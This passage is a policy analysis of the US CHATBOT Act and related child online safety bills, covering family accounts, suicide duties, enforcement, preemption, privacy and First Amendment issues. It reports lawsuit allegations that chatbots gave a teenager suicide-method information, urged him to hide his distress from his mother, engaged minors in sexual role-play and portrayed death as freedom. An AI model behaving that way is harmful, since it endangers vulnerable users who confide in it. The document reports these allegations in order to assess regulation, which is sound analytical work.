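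Their main objection concerns the Kids Online Safety Act, which is mostly about social media and has little to do with chatbots. Each chamber has its own version. The Senate's would impose a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harms to minors, including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. The House's would instead require reasonable policies against a shorter list of harms, such as sexual exploitation and threats of violence, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

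Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who leads the Senate bill, called the House version "toothless" and said the Senate would not accept it. House leaders say a duty of care would threaten free speech. The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* reports that it would also expose companies to many negligence suits. The CHATBOT Act could pass separately, but Cruz planned to take the committee's bills to the Senate floor while negotiating with the House, so this older dispute could delay it.

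The House and Senate had moved closer on other points. House negotiators dropped a provision that would have overridden state laws on children's online safety. Parents whose children died after harms on social media played a pivotal role in those talks. One of them, Maurine Molak, had flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times. The House also agreed to hold platforms responsible for what they should know about a user's age, not only for what they actually know. If a final law applied that standard to chatbots, a company would find it harder to rely on a false birth date when the user's conversations were full of middle-school homework.

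A deal through the White House could revive the argument over state AI laws. According to Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, President Trump reportedly met Cruz and Blackburn on 20 July to discuss a broad AI package that would include the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act. The White House also wants federal law to override some state AI laws. When Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked the witnesses at the 2025 hearing whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, nobody said yes, and Garcia and Raine said no. A package that included the override could give Garcia and Raine some of the federal protections they wanted while removing state protections they wanted to keep.

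As of early December 2026, the last confirmed step for the CHATBOT Act was the committee's approval on 5 August. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, decides whether the Senate takes it up. After the August vote, specialists told The Record that the Kids Online Safety Act had some chance in the session between the November elections and January, when the political calculations might change. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

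## Would the bill prevent the harms alleged?

The bill might have prevented some of the alleged harms, mainly in families where a parent had a family account and acted on what it showed. As introduced, the CHATBOT Act would have required almost nothing of a company whose chatbot was talking to a suicidal teenager. The version that senators approved in August adds duties related to suicide, which address the families' allegations much more closely, but neither version protects adults.

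### What parents could control

Under the text that the Senate Commerce Committee received in April, a parent with a family account could limit a child's time on a chatbot and turn off rewards, notifications, purchases and unprompted messages from the chatbot. The parent could also have the company regularly display a notice that the chatbot is not a person, and could limit how long the chatbot draws on earlier messages. The company would have to give the parent a full record of the conversations, with tools for analysing them "at scale", which could mean summaries or a search function.

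| Rule in the introduced text | Teen with a family account | Teen without one |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent to open an account | Required | Required |
| Time limits, rewards, notifications, purchases, unprompted messages, AI notices | Most protective setting at first; the parent can change it | Most protective setting; nobody can change it |
| Limit on the chatbot's memory | Most protective setting at first; the parent can change it | Not required |
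| Parent can read conversations | Yes | No |
| Alert if the teen tries to get around a setting | Yes | No |
| Alert if the teen talks about suicide | No | No |
| Ban on targeted advertising | Yes | Yes |

A parent who consents but declines a family account gets stricter settings and no information. This gives parents a reason to sign up, because a family account is the only way to relax the settings.

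The bill does not define "most protective". Taken literally, the term would mean a time limit of zero minutes and a memory setting that left a chatbot unable to follow a conversation, so companies would have to choose something workable. The bill would require them to offer parents several preset memory levels that balance safety against usefulness, but it has no similar instruction for time limits. One company could fix the limit for unlinked teen accounts at 30 minutes a day and another at three hours, and both could call their limit protective.

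The advertising ban has little to do with the harms alleged in the lawsuits. It also has a large exception that would let a company show an advertisement in response to a teen's latest message. If a girl wrote that she hated her body, the company could show her an advertisement for a diet product, as long as it chose the advertisement based on that message and not on her history.

### What changed in August

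In prepared remarks released by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz said the replacement text would require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from presenting obscene material to minors or "facilitating suicidal ideation". Companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources. They would also have to notify a parent, but only if the minor is connected to a family account.

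The April text contained none of these duties. Nhando had criticised their absence in May, pointing out that the bill would not have required OpenAI to act on any of the 377 messages from Adam Raine that software allegedly flagged for self-harm.

In a separate announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee described the new duty as making reasonable efforts to prevent chatbots from "materially assisting suicide", which sounds narrower than Cruz's phrase. Giving a teenager information about methods, as ChatGPT allegedly did for Adam, would be material assistance on almost any reading. Persuading a teenager that death is freedom, as it allegedly did to Mathias Habib, might encourage suicidal thoughts without materially assisting suicide. Whether the duty applies to a case like his could therefore depend on the final law's wording. Under either wording, a company that made reasonable efforts would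 not break the law every time a safeguard failed.

The committee did not describe Andy Kim's two amendments, which its announcement lists only as "Kim 1" and "Kim 2". They may draw on his earlier proposal to ban romantic interactions between chatbots and children.

### A 16-year-old in Adam Raine's position

Suppose the Act is in force when a 16-year-old opens a ChatGPT account in September for homework help, and his conversations then develop as Adam's allegedly did.

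If he gives his real age, OpenAI must notify a parent and get consent. The parent would probably agree, since most parents in Pew's survey were comfortable with their teen using a chatbot for schoolwork. But consent covers the whole account, so a parent who agrees to homework help also allows the boy's later conversations about anything else. The parent can withdraw consent at any time, and OpenAI must then disable the account, but the parent would first need a reason to do so.

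Without a family account, Adam's parents would learn nothing about his conversations, and the fixed time limit is probably his best protection under the April text. He was allegedly averaging 3.7 hours a day by March, so a one-hour limit would have cut his use by almost three-quarters, but it would not have made the remaining hour safe. Switching off rewards and notifications would change little, because the Raines mainly blame what ChatGPT wrote. The limit on unprompted messages would not stop ChatGPT from ending a reply with an offer to keep talking, because the reply as a whole responds to what he typed.

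The August version would require crisis referrals on the same account, but OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times. The duty to make reasonable efforts to avoid facilitating suicide would matter more, because it concerns what a chatbot writes after the referral, though his parents would still receive no warning.

Even under the April text, a family account would let Adam's parents read all his conversations. They could find the December message about ending his life, which he wrote four months before he died. But they would have to look for it, and his conversations eventually passed 650 messages a day, so they would depend on the company's analysis tools to find the few that mattered. The only automatic alert in the April text is for attempts to get around the settings, so even repeated talk of suicide would not trigger it.

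A family account under the August version would make the largest difference. If the company detected the danger, it would have to tell Adam's parents, perhaps in December and at the latest after he described a suicide attempt. He first described one on or after 22 March, up to 20 days before his death. A warning then could also have reduced the harm from ChatGPT's alleged advice to hide his distress from his mother.

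That outcome depends on reliable detection, and there are reasons to doubt it. OpenAI's existing parent alerts performed poorly in independent tests, and its moderation software allegedly missed Adam's last photograph. If Adam had known that his parents could read his messages, he might also have written different ones, used another chatbot, or confided in nobody.

The memory limit could make it harder for the chatbot to connect scattered signs of distress. But the April text requires deletion only from the memory the chatbot uses to generate replies, so a company could still use separate safety software to examine the full record.

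The bill would have affected the other families' cases differently. Sewell Setzer's parents were already confiscating his phone and had found him a therapist, so they would probably have acted if a family account had shown them the sexual role-play. The April text would have allowed Hero's merely sympathetic replies to Juliana Peralta, but the August text would have required referring her to help and notifying her parents. Mathias's conversations would have been the hardest to catch, because a parent who read in a summary that he had been discussing Greek philosophy might well have seen no cause for concern.

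### Which chatbots and users the bill would miss

The bill applies to a website, service or app only if providing a chatbot is its "primary function". ChatGPT and Character.AI clearly qualify. Instagram and Snapchat are mainly for sharing photos and messages, so their owners could argue that the chatbots inside them are exempt. Nhando considers this a substantial gap, because companies are building chatbots into apps with hundreds of millions of users. A regulator might reply that such a chatbot is a separate online service whose primary function is conversation. The April text does not settle the point, and a company with many teenage users would have good reason to contest it in court.

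ACT, the app industry's trade group, welcomed the bill's limited scope in *By Empowering Parents and Narrowly Defining the Tools Covered* (2026). McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to get state chatbot safety rules worded to exempt some key products. There is a reasonable case for some exemptions, since few parents need a record of their child's conversation with a shoe shop's chatbot. But a child can confide in a chatbot inside a social app as easily as in a standalone one.

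A covered company would have to apply the rules only to users it knows are minors. This includes both actual knowledge and knowledge "fairly implied" by the circumstances, and regulators must consider whether a reasonable person would have realised the user's age. The bill does not require companies to verify ages or collect new age information.

Critics of this standard predict opposite results. Nhando argues that children who give a false age will largely go unprotected, as minors in the lawsuits allegedly got around existing age rules. Mullin (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that companies will avoid liability by checking everyone's age with identity documents or face scans. Both could be right, because a cautious company might check every user while another might ignore all but the most obvious signs that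 a user is a minor and wait to see whether regulators object.

ChatGPT had allegedly stored Adam's age in its memory. A company would have trouble claiming it didn't know a user was a minor if it had stored her age, or if she had just told its chatbot that she was 13. A 15-year-old who registers as 19 and mostly asks about programming is much harder to identify as a minor.

The rules for teens have two further gaps. A company must obtain consent before a teen creates an account, and must close unapproved teen accounts that exist when the Act takes effect. But the April text doesn't plainly require it to do anything if someone joins after that with a false birth date and the company later discovers he is 15. For a child under 13, the duty to require a family account continues for as long as the child has access. And because the consent rule applies to creating accounts, a teen who can use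 a chatbot without registering would not need anyone's permission.

### Who could enforce it

The Federal Trade Commission could enforce the whole Act. A violation would count as a breach of one of the commission's rules on unfair or deceptive practices, and courts can impose civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each breach. The commission wouldn't need to prove that a chatbot had injured anyone. It could act against a company for letting thousands of known 14-year-olds open accounts without parental consent.

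State attorneys general could sue in federal court, but only over violations of sections 3 and 4, which cover family accounts for children, consent for teens and the fixed settings on unlinked teen accounts. Both sections refer to the standards for family accounts in section 5, so a state could probably sue if an account lacked the required controls. It could not sue under the Act over targeted advertising. A state could seek compensation for its residents, so some money might reach families. But no state could sue a company under the Act while the commission was already suing it over the same violation.

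Cruz did not say in his remarks whether states could enforce the new duties on suicide and obscene material. If the drafters placed those duties outside sections 3 and 4 and did not change the enforcement clause, only the federal commission could enforce them. The families would depend on that commission to enforce the part of the bill closest to their allegations.

The committee seems to have been wary of letting families sue, and not only under this bill. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee removed a private right to sue from Ed Markey's bill on the day it approved the CHATBOT Act. EPIC is a privacy group that supports Markey's bill.

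### What would happen to the families' own claims

The families' existing claims would probably survive. The April text overrides state laws, rules and regulations only where they conflict with the Act. It doesn't mention claims for injury or death, which generally rest on state law.

A company could still argue that a particular claim conflicts with the Act. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked a suit by a driver whose car had no airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. An AI company might similarly argue that Congress left control of the chatbot's memory to parents, so a jury can't hold the company liable for a setting that a parent chose.

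The argument is much weaker against the main allegations in *Raine*. A company can both obtain parental consent and stop its chatbot from advising a suicidal boy to hide his distress from his mother. Following the Act also would not prove that a company had been careful enough, since courts usually treat a safety law as a minimum standard.

The Act might help some future plaintiffs. If a company knowingly let a 15-year-old register without parental consent and he came to harm, his parents could cite that violation to seek California's presumption of negligence. They would still have to prove that the missing consent helped cause the harm, which would be difficult if they would have consented anyway. The pending cases concern events before the Act existed, and courts generally don't apply new duties to past conduct unless Congress clearly tells them to.

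One provision could unintentionally weaken future lawsuits. When the Act took effect, companies would have to close known minors' accounts that did not meet its requirements and "immediately delete" the minors' personal data. The same section gives families 90 days to request a copy, which is hard to reconcile with immediate deletion. Parents who did not yet suspect that a chatbot had harmed their child could lose their main evidence, as with the Character.AI logs.

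The clause on conflicting laws poses a greater risk to state legislatures. It expressly allows states to give greater protection to "children", which the bill defines as people under 13. If a state barred 16-year-olds from companion chatbots, a company could argue that the ban conflicts with a federal law that lets parents approve a teen's use. The omission of teens may be a drafting mistake, but it affects a lot of legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Hanson's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* identifies suicide, self-harm and emotional dependency as a primary focus of those efforts, particularly for minors.

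ACT wants the federal law to override more of these state rules, so that its members don't face a "patchwork". One national standard would be cheaper to follow, but teenagers would lose some protection in states that had gone further than Congress.

### Do parents use controls, and do the controls work?

Few parents have used similar tools on social media. Evan Spiegel, Snapchat's chief executive, told senators in January 2024 that the app had about 20 million teenage users in the United States, of whom about 400,000, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. The Washington Post reported the same month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision by the end of 2022.

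Those tools were optional, and parents had to find them. Under the CHATBOT Act, a company would offer a family account to every parent it asked for consent, and children under 13 could not use the chatbot without one. Many more parents would probably use family accounts, though a busy parent may still choose whichever option takes less time. The April text would require the Government Accountability Office to report how many parents adopted family accounts and how well each control worked. The report would be due two years after the Act took effect, or three years after it became law.

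Research on older controls gives little reason to expect large effects. In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash estimated that between 17 and 77 households would have to use an internet filter to keep one adolescent from seeing sexual material. A family account differs from a filter because it also shows parents what has happened. But the result is a reason not to assume that a control works just because it seems plausible.

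Most of the evidence on chatbots concerns whether the controls work at all. The bill's alert for attempts to bypass a setting would help with tricks such as changing a device's time zone, if the company's software detected them.

A.F., the Texas mother, used parental controls, but they did not show her what the chatbot was writing. Her experience supports giving parents better tools, and it also shows why a careful parent may not be enough to prevent harm.

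The default settings avoid part of this problem because they apply whether or not a parent acts. The August duties on companies would also avoid part of it, apart from the alert to parents. Teens with the least attentive parents would benefit from these provisions but get almost nothing from the family account.

### Surveillance and privacy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation mainly objects that Congress would make every company build the same system for watching teenagers. EFF argues that families reasonably want different things for an 8-year-old, a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, but the bill would require the same monitoring tools for all of them. EFF notes that a 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's permission to borrow a library book or search Google, and sees no reason why asking an AI assistant a question should be different.

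Supporters can reply that parents of teens may decline a family account, and that a chatbot, unlike a library book, responds when a user confides in it. The first reply is only partly successful because, as EFF points out, families who decline would still have to go through the consent process. The second is better, but it applies to a minority of conversations. Most teens use chatbots mainly for schoolwork and information, and for them the comparison with a library is fair.

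A full record could also reveal a teenager's messages to the person they need protection from. A girl might ask a chatbot whether her father's behaviour is abuse, and the bill would let him read the question. The April text does not expressly require companies to tell teens that a parent can read their messages, and it does not let a 17-year-old keep any subjects private.

A less intrusive design would alert parents to signs of danger without giving them full transcripts, as OpenAI's voluntary system is meant to do. The August version of the bill strengthens the case for this design because it requires such alerts. Once a company has to tell parents that a teen is suicidal, access to every other conversation adds less protection but intrudes just as much on the teen's privacy. But alerts miss some signs of danger that a parent who can read the transcripts may notice. The right balance probably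 depends on the child's age, and the bill treats everyone from 13 to 17 alike.

EFF also warned in its letter to the committee, *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), that hackers, identity thieves and lawyers in civil suits would all want these conversations. Companies already store many of them, so the risk exists without the bill. But a duty to provide a "full record" could force a company to keep messages that a teen wanted to delete. The bankruptcy of Character Technologies shows that a company's promise to protect such records may not outlast the company.

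### Free speech

Parental consent may be the part of the bill most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Minors have a First Amendment right to receive lawful speech, and a company could argue that the bill makes that right depend on a parent's permission. The libertarian Reason Foundation also sees First Amendment problems in the bill, and EFF sees them in the product design rules in Markey's bill.

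The most relevant precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The majority doubted that a state could bar children from hearing protected speech unless their parents consented first. It also rejected the state's psychological research because the studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression. Much of the research on chatbots and adolescent mental health also shows only correlation.

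The sponsors can reply that requiring consent burdens speech less than a ban does, and that a chatbot responding to one child's disclosures differs from a video game sold to everyone. The case law is also unsettled. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring parental consent for minors' social media accounts while a challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. The duty to prevent chatbots from assisting suicide looks safer from constitutional challenge than the consent rule, because it covers a narrow kind of speech and a grave harm.

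### Is Congress overreacting?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, warns lawmakers against moral panic. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, its analyst Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are reusing ideas that failed for social media, including age checks, bans and rules based on the idea that children are addicted. She opposes legal time limits and bans on targeted advertising, and thinks critics have made sycophancy a scapegoat.

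She nonetheless praises the bill, which she calls flawed, for its emphasis on parents, who could set time limits themselves. She also accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a "clear need" for effective rules, and recommends that policymakers address chatbots' conversations with suicidal children. The August version moved towards her position on that point.

Ambrose is right that uncertain research on loneliness is a poor basis for sweeping restrictions. But the case for intervening when a minor describes a suicide attempt requires only evidence that chatbots sometimes respond badly, and tests have produced plenty of it.

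To deal with false ages, she also suggests that operating systems let parents mark a device as a child's, which the device would then signal to apps and websites. A parent would enter the age once, and chatbot companies would not have to collect identity documents. Combined with the CHATBOT Act, the signal would make it harder for a company to deny knowing that a user was a minor. It would miss children whose parents never set it and those who, like Sewell, look for another device.

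### Should the duty fall on companies instead?

Some of the bill's supporters share part of Matthew Raine's concern about shifting responsibility to parents. In endorsements published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), the HSA Coalition wrote that mandatory family accounts may help spare children from harm, but that "even that safeguard still rests on the vigilance of parents and family."

Other groups would start by regulating the product itself. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids' Online Safety Right* argues that chatbots can foster emotional dependence because they remember conversations and simulate relationships. It supports Markey's bill, which limits such designs regardless of what a parent chooses. Nhando objects that the CHATBOT Act would not require companies to test chatbots for child safety before release, or to keep a safeguard once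 they had introduced it. This objection is relevant to the Raines' allegation that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm shortly before launching GPT-4o. The April text would not have prevented such a change. The August duty of reasonable efforts might, if a regulator could show that dropping a working safeguard was unreasonable.

CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, makes the opposite complaint. Its *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* (2026) says the committee's bills would replace parents' discretion with federal mandates based on vague standards. "Reasonable efforts" is certainly vague, but a more precise rule, such as a list of phrases that must trigger an alert, would be easier both to follow and to satisfy without protecting anyone.

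Parental controls and duties on companies can work together. Parents know things about a child that companies don't, such as a recent death in the family or the end of a friendship, while companies can see messages sent when parents are asleep. The August version uses both, but it relies on the family account to warn parents, the step that might have mattered most for Adam. A company that has a record of parental consent for a teen should already have some way to contact a parent. The bill could require the company to use that contact for emergency warnings even if the parent had declined a family account, without giving the parent access to any conversations.

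Rules for minors would still not protect adults. Liu reported that civil rights groups led by the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology criticised the committee's package for setting no enforceable AI rules on transparency, discrimination and personal data for people of all ages. Such rules would not directly address suicide either. Protecting someone like Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, would require a duty on companies that doesn't depend on a parent, such as a duty to test a chatbot's responses to suicidal users before releasing it.
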